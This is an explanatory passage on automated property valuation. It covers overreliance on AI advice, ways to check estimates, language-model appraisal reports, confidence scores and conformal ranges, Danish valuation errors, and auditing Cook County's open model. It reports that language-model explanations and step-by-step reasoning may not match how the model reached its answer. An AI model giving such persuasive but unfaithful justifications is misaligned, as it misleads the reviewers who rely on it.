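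In five experiments, 731 people looked for the correct exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. Highlighting the suggested route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than the highlighted route, and about as much as no explanation. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

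The theory had also predicted an improvement in the medium mazes, so it predicts the direction of a change in behavior better than it predicts when the change will occur. The maze answers were also unusually easy to check because every wrong route went through a wall, whereas a bad valuation has no such visible mark. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the part of the route beyond the wall in blue, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

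An assessor's office can apply the same reasoning. A check is worth making if p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the valuation contains a certain kind of serious error, d is the chance that the check would find it, L is the loss that a correction would prevent, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose one home in 50 has a wrong floor area, a check finds 80 percent of these errors, and each error costs the owner $500 in excess tax. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $500, or $8 per home, which could cover a clerk's time to look at a building plan. A $100 site visit that is equally good at finding the error is worth making only for homes where the chance of an error is above one in four.

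This calculation combines everyone's costs and benefits, but the owner gains the $500 while the reviewer spends the time. A reviewer with a long queue may therefore skip checks that are well worth making.

Even a diligent reviewer can't verify a predicted sale price the way they can verify a route through a maze, because identical houses sell for different amounts. When an output can't be verified, Fok and Weld recommend relying on the person or the model, whichever is more likely to be right given what is known at the time. They object to judging a reviewer by whether each accepted output later proved correct. A reviewer who sensibly accepts a $300,000 valuation has not made a mistake just because a bidding war pushes the price to $340,000.

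### A parole study with a different result

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this view in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They built profiles of parole candidates from real criminal records and asked 48 members of the public to grant or deny parole. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was by ethnicity and which features contributed to the bias.

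The charts seemed to help. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on White candidates was 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. Across the same three conditions, the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45 to 53 to 63 percent, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent.

However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and shorter series produce larger accuracy gaps by chance. If someone is right 60 percent of the time for both groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 28 points with four decisions per group, 20 with eight and 14 with sixteen. The reported gaps are all slightly smaller than these. This arithmetic suggests that the different numbers of decisions could account for the entire fall in the accuracy gap, although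 Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the study that they would not distort the results. The share of correct denials is also unstable in the shortest series, which included only four people who had gone on to reoffend.

Even if the charts did make people fairer, they could not have helped anyone work out which recommendations were wrong. The researchers generated the charts with random numbers and balanced the recommendations so that half were right. People agreed with the AI about as often with the charts as without them. A general reminder that a model may be biased could still change how a reviewer judges cases. That would be worthwhile, and a larger study with equal numbers of questions could test for it.

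### Five ways to check a valuation

A reviewer who wants evidence about a particular valuation has several options, and they catch different errors.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace a fact to its source record | Typing mistakes, outdated entries, a garage that no longer exists | Errors in the source; facts that nobody recorded |
| Recompute the estimate | Software faults, the wrong model version, copying and rounding mistakes | Wrong inputs and bad rules, which produce the same wrong answer again |
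| Run a second, independent model | Peculiarities of one method | Errors in data that both models use |
| Compare nearby sales that the model did not use | Estimates far from local prices | Anything unusual about this house; small errors |
| Visit the house | Damage, renovations, unrecorded extensions, problems next door | Mistakes about the market |

**Tracing a fact** is usually the easiest check, and the only one with a simple right answer. If the notice lists 1,629 square feet and the builder's plans show 1,269, someone has swapped two digits. The reviewer has to compare the notice with the plans, because the database that produced the notice may contain the same error.

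**Recomputing** an output requires the same model and the same input record. It would have exposed a mix-up between the two model versions that Cook County used in 2024. But a matching result is little evidence that the value is reasonable. The two-tree model from the county's tutorial will give $187,627 for the Ames house every time anyone runs it on the same record, even if the house is missing its roof.

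**A second model** that uses the same records as the first is a less independent check than it appears. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, but the record includes an extension that was never built, which adds $40,000 to any estimate. One model's estimate is a further $5,000 too high, and the other's is $3,000 lower than it would otherwise be, so they return $345,000 and $337,000. The reviewer is reassured by the $8,000 difference, although both estimates are around $40,000 too high. In general, subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the error they share and leaves only the difference between their separate errors. Agreement is better evidence when the models use different sources, such as the tax record for one and a recent survey of the house for the other.

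**Nearby sales** avoid this problem if the model was not trained on them. Cook County trains its model on nine years of sales, so a reviewer there would need sales from after the training period or some that the office had held back. In the Ames example, three of the tutorial's ten other sales are in the same neighborhood as the target house. They sold for about $122, $113 and $110 per square foot. At those prices, the 1,629-square-foot target house would be worth roughly $199,000, $185,000 or $180,000. If the office had held these sales back, a reviewer could have used them to reject an estimate of $240,000, but not to choose between the tutorial's estimates of $187,627 from two trees and about $199,000 from ten. Nearby sales also can't settle a dispute over damage, like the one in Castricum.

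**A site visit** can settle a dispute of that kind if the visitor gets inside. It is the only check that can reveal a fact missing from every database. It is also the most expensive, and an inspector who knows the house perfectly can still misjudge the market. An office could run the cheaper checks on every home by computer and send people only where the results conflict, but it would miss homes where all the data are wrong in the same way.

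### When a language model drafts the report

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can estimate a price and write a fluent justification for it. In *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025) tested three such models on homes in King County in the United States, Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. The models did best on average when the researchers gave them ten past sales, five of nearby homes and five of similar ones. Their estimates were then nearly as accurate as those of a gradient-boosted model like Cook County's. The language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so this comparison is out of date.

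Geerts and colleagues asked each language model to name the five features that had mattered most, and compared its answer with the SHAP rankings from the gradient-boosted model. The lists broadly agreed, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the language models were trustworthy. But features such as floor area are well known to affect house prices, so a language model could name them without having used them in its estimate. The researchers acknowledge that checking whether it did use them would take expert assessment or deliberate attempts to catch the model out.

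The same doubt applies to the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. Sun also examines whether existing tests of that match are reliable for step-by-step reasoning. Since specialists are still questioning those tests, a reviewer in a tax office can't be expected to tell from the text alone whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

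Reviewers do better with the source than with the model's account of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

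| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |

The difference in overall accuracy was too small to be statistically significant, but the groups differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made. The averages imply that people accepted about 60 percent of the wrong answers when they had the AI explanation, about 26 percent when they had the full article, and about 19 percent when they had the paragraphs. But people with the paragraphs also rejected the most correct answers, about 16 percent, compared with 9 percent for the full article and 2 percent for the explanation.

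The explanations in this study were rather unfair to participants. Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. An AI instructed to argue both sides might do less harm. Still, an office makes a similar request when it asks a language model to write up a valuation.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People overrelied less when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself.

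Citations help most if people open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the underlying documents one click away on the same page. Participants rated the documents the most useful information they had, whether or not the AI was right, but consulted them less often when the AI also offered a written explanation. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that linked to sources on other websites, where people opened at least one link only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Overreliance was still lower with the links, perhaps because the names of the sources were reassuring. That would be a risk in a valuation report, because a link labeled "county deed record" looks equally reassuring when the record shows a different price from the report.

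A drafted report should put the relevant line of the record beside each claim and give its calculations in a form the reviewer can rerun. Suppose a draft values a house by starting from a nearby sale at $195,500, adding 3 percent because prices have risen since, and subtracting $4,000 because the other house has a garage. The result should be $197,365. The reviewer can check the arithmetic with a spreadsheet and the sale price against the deed. The 3 percent and the $4,000 need separate evidence, such as a local price index and sales of similar houses with and without garages.

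Checking the sales cited in a draft will not reveal any that it left out. A language model can cite three real sales accurately and omit four others that point to a lower value. To find the omitted sales, the reviewer has to search the sales records independently, using limits on distance, date and size set before reading the draft.

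## What does a confidence range promise?

The three nearby sales in the Ames example supported values from about $180,000 to $199,000, but didn't show where between those figures the right value lay. A confidence range shows this uncertainty, which a single figure of $187,627 hides. Coverage is the share of cases in which the sale price falls inside the range. A 90 percent range is useful only if someone has compared such ranges with sale prices.

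### Standard deviations, scores and stars

Mortgage lenders often see uncertainty expressed as a forecast standard deviation (FSD), the expected spread of later sale prices around an estimate, as a percentage. Gordon, then director of collateral modeling at Freddie Mac, explained the measure to lenders in *Metrics Matter* in 2005. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of sale prices will fall within one FSD of the estimate, 80 percent within 1.28 and 90 percent within 1.65. For a home estimated at $300,000 with an FSD of 10 percent, the 68 percent range is $270,000 to $330,000, and the 90 percent range is $250,500 to $349,500. A vendor can therefore make the same model look more precise by reporting the range for a lower probability.

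Many vendors also give a confidence score, which is harder to interpret. Dohnert (2025), in *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs*, says that three vendors might rate the same property "92", "B" and "High". Even numerical scores can measure different things. Clear Capital's *FSD (forecast standard deviation)* explains that some scores are 100 minus the FSD. A score of 93 then means an FSD of 7 percent, although many readers would take it for a 93 percent chance of being right. The score in MLS Now's *Realist Automated Value Model (AVM)* runs from 60 to 100 and describes how reliable and useful the data are, with the FSD shown separately. Star ratings also need a key. RPR's *What are RVM® and AVM estimated values?*, written for users of a US property data service, explains that two stars mean the sale price will probably be within 25 percent of the estimate 90 percent of the time,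 while for one star the margin is 30 percent.

MISMO, the standards body of the US mortgage industry, has tried to end this confusion with a common score from 0 to 100 percent. The score is the probability that an estimate is within 10 percent of the true market value (Chrisman Commentary, 2026). The standard became final in April 2026, when MISMO (2026) named six companies that had implemented it. The table converts several ratings to this scale, assuming errors follow a bell curve and each vendor's claim is true.

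| Rating | Implied FSD | Chance of being within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common score of 93 | 5.5% | 93% |
| Score of 93, calculated as 100 minus the FSD | 7% | 85% |
| Freddie Mac's "high" confidence in 2005, at its limit | 13% | 56% |
| RPR, two stars | 15.2% | 49% |
| RPR, one star | 18.2% | 42% |
| Freddie Mac's "medium" confidence in 2005, at its limit | 20% | 38% |

So a single star can describe a better estimate than "medium" does. The common score puts these ratings in the same form, but each developer still calculates its own, so one vendor's 90 may be right 90 percent of the time and another's only 75 percent. The score also doesn't show how large the misses are. With a score of 80, the 20 percent of estimates that miss could be off by 12 percent or by half the value of the house.

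### Testing a vendor's claim

Lenders can check how accurate a score is by testing it on recent sales. Gordon recommends using sales that are not yet in the public records, because the model may already have been trained on older ones. The lender calculates the share of sale prices that fall within one FSD of the estimate and compares it with 68 percent. Each home can have its own FSD, so the lender can test homes that are easy and hard to value together.

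Suppose a vendor reports an FSD of 10 percent for 200 homes, but only 110 of them (55 percent) sell within 10 percent of the estimate. Chance would rarely produce such a large shortfall among 200 sales. The errors look more like those of a model with an FSD of 13 percent. If the lender had tested only 20 homes and 11 had sold within that range, the same 55 percent would be weak evidence.

The European AVM Alliance's *European Standards for Statistical Valuation Methods for Residential Properties* (2022) distinguishes tests in which the lender picks the homes and withholds the prices from tests on the vendor's own database. The lender's samples tend to be small. A test on the vendor's database can use far more sales, but the lender has to rely on the vendor's assurance that the model had no access to the prices.

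A vendor could pass Gordon's test by exaggerating every FSD, because the test only checks whether at least 68 percent of prices fall inside the range. It could also pass by giving every home the same average FSD, but then the lender couldn't tell which estimates to distrust. To catch both, the lender should test each confidence band separately and reject ranges that are much wider than the errors require.

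### Building a range from past errors

An office can also build ranges directly from its model's past errors, without assuming a bell curve. The method is called split conformal prediction, and it works with any model, including one that nobody can interpret. For a range that should contain the sale price with probability 1 − α, the steps are:

1. Set aside *n* past sales and train the model on the others.
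2. Estimate the price of each sale that was set aside, and divide the size of the error by the estimate.
3. Sort these relative errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call it *q*.
5. For a new home with estimate *E*, report the range from *E*(1 − *q*) to *E*(1 + *q*).

With 99 sales and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 18 percent, a home estimated at €300,000 gets a margin of €54,000 and a range of €246,000 to €354,000. A home estimated at €150,000 gets a range of €123,000 to €177,000. The errors are percentages of the estimate because the estimate is the only figure the office has when it prints the range.

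The guarantee comes from ranking the errors by size. It requires the sales to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Once the new home has sold, its error can be ranked with the other 99, and it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than *q* and the price is inside the range. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new home.

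With only eight sales, a 90 percent range requires the ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so the method cannot give a finite range. With nine sales, the range depends entirely on the largest error.

Luck also matters in larger samples, because the 90 percent is an average over all the sets of sales the office might have held back. For a particular set of 99 sales, the true coverage will typically be within about three percentage points of 90 percent, and for a set of 999, within one point.

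*Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo from 2016 and 2017. The researchers used a third of the sales to train a gradient-boosted model, a third to measure its errors and a third to test the ranges. The model was fairly accurate, with 71 percent of its estimates within 10 percent of the sale price and 94 percent within 20 percent.

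Coverage was close to 90 percent for every version of the method tested. Relative errors gave the narrowest ranges, but their median width was still about 32 percent of the sale price. For an apartment at the average price of 4.28 million kroner, that is a range of nearly 1.4 million. Ranges this wide are useful to a bank that wants to know its risk over thousands of loans, but less useful to an owner who suspects an error of 8 percent.

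### Ninety percent overall, seventy for some

An office could truthfully report 90 percent coverage and still give poor ranges to a large group of owners. If the ranges contain the sale price for 95 percent of the homes in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, and for 70 percent of the rest, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. Yet homes in the smaller group are six times as likely to sell outside their range, and they account for 60 percent of the misses.

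No method can fix this completely without further assumptions. An owner would like a range that is right 90 percent of the time for homes exactly like theirs, but few or no other sales match a home in every respect. Hjort and colleagues cite a proof that a method can guarantee such coverage for every possible home only if its ranges are infinitely wide. Offices can instead aim for correct coverage within groups of homes.

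The simplest way is to run the five steps separately for each group, such as each city district. But errors on one side of a district border may help predict those on the other. Spatially weighted conformal prediction therefore gives more weight to errors from nearby sales. In one version that Hjort and colleagues tested, the weight falls to a half at 800 meters and a sixteenth at 1,600 meters. Another version weights all sales within one kilometer equally and ignores the rest.

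Suppose a home has 20 past sales next door, 40 at a distance of 800 meters and 160 at 1,600 meters, and the groups have total weights of 20, 20 and 10. The sales next door are 9 percent of the sample but carry 40 percent of the weight. The office sorts the errors as before and moves up the list until it reaches 90 percent of the total weight. If the model does badly on this street, the large errors next door will widen the range.

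Hjort and colleagues checked how evenly the ranges performed across Oslo, by city district and on a finer grid of squares. Separate ranges for each district did best in the district comparison, as expected, since both used the same borders. On the grid, the spatial weights did better. They helped most when the errors were in plain kroner, because the ordinary method then gives a cheap apartment the same margin as an expensive one.

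However, the best results generally came from conformalized quantile regression rather than spatial weighting. This method trains a model to predict a low and a high price for each home, then uses the set-aside sales to move both limits outward or inward. If the model predicts €270,000 to €340,000 and past sales show that such ranges need another €8,000 on each side, the owner sees €262,000 to €348,000. Spatial weights hardly improved this method because its ranges already varied from place to place. Hjort and colleagues add that a 2024 study of San Francisco found similarly even coverage when it grouped homes by other features. If spatial weights do improve the ranges, the model or its measure of error may therefore have missed something about location.

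Hjort works for the company that supplied the Oslo data, although the code is public and the paper does not favor the method in its title. A more important limitation for tax offices is that the study covers only apartments in one city and compares groups only by location. Some of the worst-served homes may not be in the same area. Run-down houses could be the group with 70 percent coverage, but Cook County gives nearly all its homes the same condition code, so its staff could not pick them out to check.

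A range can also have correct coverage and still be unfair. If a model tends to overvalue cheap homes, their sale prices will cluster near the bottom of their ranges. An office that publishes the range but taxes the midpoint will overtax their owners, so it needs a ratio study as well.

### When the market moves or the house is unusual

The argument about ranks fails if prices change after the office has measured the errors. If every home lost a tenth of its value and the errors followed a bell curve, coverage for the earlier range of €246,000 to €354,000 would drop from 90 percent to about 79 percent. Almost all the misses would be homes that sold for less than the bottom of the range, which is the error that hurts a lender most.

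Hjort and colleagues did not test for this. They split the sales at random, so the model trained on sales from the same months as the ones it had to predict, and they list changes over time as a subject for further work. The Cook County Assessor's Office tests its model harder by holding back the most recent 10 percent of sales, about 40,000. Errors from those sales would be a more realistic basis for ranges. But the office then retrains the model on all the sales before it values homes, so the errors would come from a slightly older version of the model.

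One remedy is to give recent errors more weight, as the spatial method does for nearby ones. Another is to adjust the target after each sale. An office that wants 90 percent coverage could lower α by 0.009 after every miss, which widens the next range, and raise it by 0.001 after every hit. One miss and nine hits cancel out, so over time about one sale in ten falls outside its range. Adjusting after each sale suits a lender that learns of new sales every week better than a tax office that sets all its values for January 1 and may not see the relevant prices until months later.

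Unusual homes have too few similar sales to measure the errors. A converted chapel would get the same 18 percent margin as the apartments around it. Under the European AVM Alliance's standards, such a property should receive a low confidence rating. A model may also return no value for it. The Alliance's *Glossary of Terms & Definitions* defines "hit rate" as the share of attempted cases that produce a value, and "coverage" as the broader ability to return an acceptable result. A vendor that advertises 95 percent coverage may mean only that its model nearly always produces a value.

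### What reviewers might do with a range

Correct ranges can still lead to bad decisions. A reviewer who has seen the inside of the €300,000 home and thinks it is worth €255,000 may drop the objection because that figure is inside the range. But the range describes how far off the model usually is, and it is not evidence against what the reviewer saw in the kitchen. The owner could also misread the range and treat €246,000 as a value the office has already conceded.

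In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a warning about the particular apartment helped people more than the model's formula did. Similarly, a range beside every estimate might help a reviewer less than an occasional note that a range is unusually wide because only four similar homes have sold nearby. The analogy is loose because a range might be easier to use than a formula.

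An assessor's office could test this at little cost. It could have reviewers value the same homes with the estimate alone, with a range, or with a warning on the widest tenth of ranges, and later compare their figures with the sale prices. The test would have to count the good estimates that reviewers made worse as well as the bad ones they corrected, because otherwise a display that made people distrust every estimate would look like a success.

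### Rounding and cascades

Uncertainty can also change what happens to the owner or borrower. In the mildest case, the Cook County Assessor's Office rounds values to the nearest $1,000 to indicate that they are estimates, but a figure of $188,000 for the Ames house still suggests a margin of only $500. If the county's model were about as precise as the one in Oslo, a 90 percent margin would be around $30,000. Rounding to the nearest $60,000 would convey that margin, but it could also put two nearly identical homes $60,000 apart, so rounding is a poor way to express this much uncertainty.

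Clear Capital's *When to use AVMs and appraisals in property valuation* describes a cascade, in which a lender requests a value from one provider and moves to the next if the confidence is too low. National Mortgage Professional's *Understanding AVM Cascades for Compliance and Efficiency* reports that most cascades use three models for a given set of rules, often chosen county by county, and advises testing them about every quarter. It recommends using another kind of valuation if all three fail.

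The US home-equity lender Homebridge accepts the first model's value if the FSD is 20 or less, according to its *Valuation Policy*. Otherwise it tries a second vendor, and if that fails too, it offers the borrower an opinion from a real estate broker. The limit is generous because, if errors follow a bell curve, about one home in six at that limit would sell for at least 20 percent less than its estimate, which could wipe out the equity behind the loan.

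For the second vendor, the lender's policy requires a "Common Confidence Score" of 20 or less. If that is MISMO's score, where higher is better, the rule accepts only estimates with at most a 20 percent chance of being close and rejects all the more reliable ones. This is probably a slip, which is easy to make when one number should be low and the other high, and the lender may well apply the right rule in practice.

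Even a correctly written cascade tends to select overconfident models. Suppose a home is too unusual for any model to value well, and each of three models has a 10 percent chance of wrongly reporting high confidence. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one model does so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. Models that use the same public records will often share their mistakes, which brings the figure closer to 10 percent. Lenders can reduce this risk by testing the values that the whole cascade accepts, since good test results for each model separately don't show that the cascade is reliable. They should also fix the order of the models in advance, so that nobody can keep trying models until one gives a value high enough for the loan.

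A tax office could use the width of a range in a similar way, to choose which homes a person should review.

### Denmark's 20 percent discount

Denmark allows for uncertainty in its property assessments when it calculates the tax. Since 2024, owners have paid property tax on 80 percent of the assessed value, so an assessment can be up to 25 percent too high before the taxable amount exceeds what the home is worth (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

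The 20 percent discount does less to make taxes fair between neighbors. If two apartments are each worth 3 million kroner, and the state values one correctly and the other at 3.6 million, their taxable values are 2.4 million and 2.88 million. Neither owner pays tax on more than the apartment is worth, but one still pays 20 percent more than the other. A legislature can also cancel the discount by raising the rate, since a 1 percent tax on 80 percent of the value is the same as a 0.8 percent tax on all of it.

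Denmark could instead tax each home at the bottom of its own range, so that owners with the least certain valuations got the largest discount. This would reward missing information, though it sounds fairer. Owners would gain by keeping inspectors out, and some of the largest discounts would go to villas too unusual to value well. A flat discount avoids this incentive because it doesn't depend on how uncertain each valuation is.

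Neither design protects owners from an error that affects many homes at once, and the Danish system has had several such errors. In September 2026 the tax authorities admitted that a fault in the valuation model had affected about 100,000 owner-occupied apartments, roughly a third of the national total. Elmelund (2026), in *100.000 ejendomsvurderinger lavet forkert* ("100,000 property valuations done wrong"), reports that about 20,000 of the valuations were off by more than 20 percent, some too high and others too low. The head of the valuation agency called the error regrettable but denied that it caused major problems for most of the owners.

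The agency had also found an error affecting around 30,000 single-story shops and offices. *Skat retter fejl* ("Tax authority corrects errors"; Hvidtfeldt-Bøjlesen, 2026) reports that the correction raises land values by more than 70 percent for one type of property. That land had been undervalued, so the discount was applied to a tax base that was already far too low.

Delays have also made the valuations harder to rely on. The state calculated the housing tax for 2025 and 2026 from provisional valuations. In July, Bøttkjær (2026) tested the politicians' stopgap solution against more than 20,000 sales for the newspaper Jyllands-Posten and warned that the tax could end up completely wrong (*Vi har kortlagt 20.000 bolighandler*, "We have mapped 20,000 home sales").

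Under a separate rule that applied until November 2026, the agency rejected Danish owners' complaints about errors unless a correction would change the valuation by more than 20 percent, according to B.T.'s *Skatteminister vil tvinge styrelse til at rette fejl i vurderinger* (2026) ("Tax minister will force agency to correct errors in valuations"). An owner whose apartment was valued 18 percent too high because of a wrong floor area could prove the mistake and still pay 18 percent too much. Such a margin makes sense for differences of opinion about the market, where nobody can say which figure is right, but not for a floor area that anyone can look up. The tax minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, made a similar distinction when he ended the practice with immediate effect, saying that the agency must correct plainly false information whatever the size of the error.

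The remedy for the 100,000 apartments still depends on the size of the expected change in value. B.T.'s *100.000 ejerlejligheder kan ende med ny ejendomsvurdering* (2026) ("100,000 apartments may get a new valuation") reports that the agency plans to automatically adjust about a third of the valuations, those it expects to change by more than 20 percent or at least 300,000 kroner. It will contact the other owners, who can ask for a new valuation, though those whose apartments were valued too low have little reason to do so.

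## What can an outsider check when the code is open?

The newspaper Jyllands-Posten tested Denmark's stopgap housing tax from outside by comparing it with more than 20,000 sales. This kind of test can show that values are wrong, but explaining why requires examining the model and its data. What an outsider can learn depends on their audit access, meaning what they may inspect or run.

### Degrees of access

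| Access | What an outsider can find out | What they still can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published statistics | Whether the office reports acceptable errors overall | Whether it calculated them correctly |
| All values, with sale prices | Whether the office overvalues cheap homes or certain areas | Why it does so |
| Queries to the live model | How an estimate changes when one entry changes | How the office trained the model |
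| Code | Which features, exclusions and rounding rules the office chose | What the model learned about prices, which depends on the data |
| Code with data | Whether the published method gives the published estimates | Whether the data are true, and what staff changed afterwards |
| Code, data and logs | Which model run produced each value, and who changed it | Whether a logged change was justified |

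Open data can be more useful to an outsider than open code. A journalist can measure whether a tax office overvalues cheap homes with every valuation and sale price, but not with the code alone. Yakima County, in Washington State, publishes test results for its five 2026 regression models together with the verified sales behind them, so residents can recalculate the results themselves.

Outsiders can also build their own model. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has not reassessed property regularly since the 1970s. Pro-Housing Pittsburgh's *New Report* describes how, in July 2026, a local campaign group used public data and open-source models to estimate current values for the county's homes. Without access to the county's methods, the group found that the county often assigns very different values to neighboring plots of land with nearly identical characteristics. The group's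 estimates need checking too, because it wants regular reassessments.

Query access is less common than it might seem. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *api-res-avm* describes an interface that returns the residential model's estimate for a home but works only on the county's private network. An outsider who wants to know how an extra bathroom would change the estimate has to download the code and data and run the model.

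### Rerunning Cook County's model

Before 2019, the Cook County Assessor's Office released its models and code only when a freedom of information request or a court order forced it to. In April 2019 Fritz Kaegi, then the new assessor, voluntarily put the code and data online (*Cook County Assessor's Office Publicly Releases Residential Assessment Code and Models*, 2019). A vendor supplied the 2018 values for Chicago, and the office lists the model behind them as unavailable.

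The current model runs as a series of scripts:

1. Ingest: a script collects home records and past sales from the office's internal database.
2. Train: the software fits the decision trees to past sales and tests them.
3. Assess: the model values every home, and the script applies fixed adjustments such as rounding.
4. Evaluate: a script calculates errors and ratio statistics for different areas.
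5. Interpret: a script calculates feature contributions and finds comparable sales.
6. Finalize: a script records the details of the run and writes a performance report.
7. Upload and export: two scripts send the results to the office's storage and to the spreadsheets that analysts review.

Outsiders can't run the first step, which collects the data, or the last, because both need the office's internal systems. They instead download the files that the collection script produced, which the office has published for every year from 2021 to 2026. They can read the script, but they can't test whether it copied the internal records correctly.

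The same code can give different results with different versions of the software it relies on, so the office publishes a list of exact versions and a ready-made package with the latest code and everything it needs. Fitting the model takes about 6 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have. Training also involves chance, since the software considers only a random subset of features for each tree. To repeat a run exactly, an outsider needs the same settings and random seed, the number that fixes those choices.

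The last task is to compare the model's estimates with the owners' notices. Suppose a researcher reruns the 2026 model for 1,000 homes, and 850 of the estimates match the notices to the nearest $1,000. That would be strong evidence that the office used the published method for those 850 homes. The other 150 would be harder to interpret, because the researcher couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from an analyst's override, a corrected record or a different version of the model.

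The Cook County Assessor's Office stores the outputs of every model run internally under a unique identifier, so it can distinguish differences that arose in the model from those that arose later more easily than an outsider can. A researcher could do the same with a file of the model's estimates before anyone reviewed them. The office published such a file, of "first pass values", in 2019. Publishing one every year would be an easy improvement.

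### Two final models in 2024

The data fault of 2024 shows what outsiders can learn from a public record. The model's documentation lists both final runs: 2024-02-06-relaxed-tristan for the townships of Rogers Park and West, and 2024-03-17-stupefied-maya for the rest of Chicago. The office says it made the second model out of caution, because few homes had sold in 2023 and it wanted to include as many valid sales as possible.

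Both sets of input files are public, so an outsider can check the office's claim that the missing sales had a tiny effect. A researcher can list the sales that appear only in the second file, train a model on each file and value every home in the two townships with both models. The largest differences matter as well as the average, because a few dozen homes' values could have moved by $20,000 even if the average change was $200.

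However, the Cook County Assessor's Office disclosed this fault itself, so the case is weak evidence that outsiders catch errors. An automated count of activity on the office's code page, made after the 2025 model came out, lists 152 reported problems and suggestions, 146 of them from six people who had also written code for the project. Outsiders may well study the model without reporting anything there, but the count provides no evidence that many volunteers are auditing it.

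### OpenAVMKit

Cook County's scripts are written for its own databases and property classes, so another county would have to rewrite much of them. The Center for Land Economics, a US nonprofit, developed OpenAVMKit, a free software library that makes this kind of work easier to repeat elsewhere. The user describes the local files in a settings file, then uses the library to assemble and clean the data and train models. The library includes several types of model, from linear regression to gradient boosting, and tools for ratio studies.

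When tax offices use a shared software library, a critic who has learned it for one county can check another without starting again. Even if an office doesn't use the library, a critic can use it to build an independent estimate, as the Pittsburgh group did with open-source models. If the office and the critic both use the library, its bugs can affect both estimates.

In the twelve states that restrict access to sale prices, an outsider can use the library but may have no data to train a model on.

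### What stays hidden

A successful rerun doesn't show that the input data is correct, so owners still have to check their own records. For the 2021 reassessment of Chicago, the office published a searchable table, *Residential Modeling Characteristics (Chicago)*, where owners could look up what the office had on file about their home at the time of modeling.

Some inputs also come from judgments that outsiders can't repeat. The Cook County Assessor's Office publishes the land rate per square foot that its valuation staff set for each neighborhood, but the data file doesn't show how they chose it. Dutch owners fought in court over a similar gap. In 2026 the office also greatly expanded its analysts' checks on which past sales are valid, and their decisions now override the algorithm's. An outsider can see which sales remain in the training file, but would need the analysts' notes to understand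 why they kept one sale and dropped another.

An outsider also can't be sure that the office ran the version it published. A close match between the rerun and the notices makes this likely for most homes, but the office could have treated a small group differently. Logs would help if nobody could alter them. The office says it keeps all model outputs permanently, and its deletion tool blocks the deletion of runs from earlier assessment years. But the documentation includes a way around this for clearing out old test runs, which is to move a run into the folder for the coming year and delete it there. There is no sign that anyone has misused these instructions, but an auditor would still want a copy of the log that the office doesn't control.

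The largest gap in Cook County is the changes made to values after the model runs, because the code contains neither the analysts' corrections nor the results of appeals. An owner could rerun the model perfectly, get $188,000, and still not know why the value on the notice is $205,000.

### Is source code the right thing to demand?

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), an article by Kroll, Huey and colleagues in computer science and law, makes the best-known argument against relying on code. It argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Disclosure is not sufficient because even experts miss errors when they read code, and the behavior of a program that learns from data depends on those data. A reader also can't tell whether the operator ran the disclosed program. Even if the published code for a lottery were flawless, an official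 could rerun the draw until a friend won.

Open code is not necessary, because the operator can prove some things without disclosing it. Kroll and colleagues concentrate on procedural regularity, meaning that the authority fixed its rules before it saw the cases and applied the same rules to everyone. The operator can demonstrate this with cryptography. But regular treatment is only part of fairness, since a model that overvalues every cheap home by the same rule would pass this test.

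*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against the demand that people must understand how an AI system works internally before anyone may use it for sensitive decisions. The paper points out that a hospital authorizes a surgeon without a theory of how her brain works, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw permission. It also cites a clinical test in which understanding a model's internal state did not by itself produce safe answers. The test found a gap of 53 percentage points between how often researchers could detect a hazard in that internal state and how often the model's answer reflected it.

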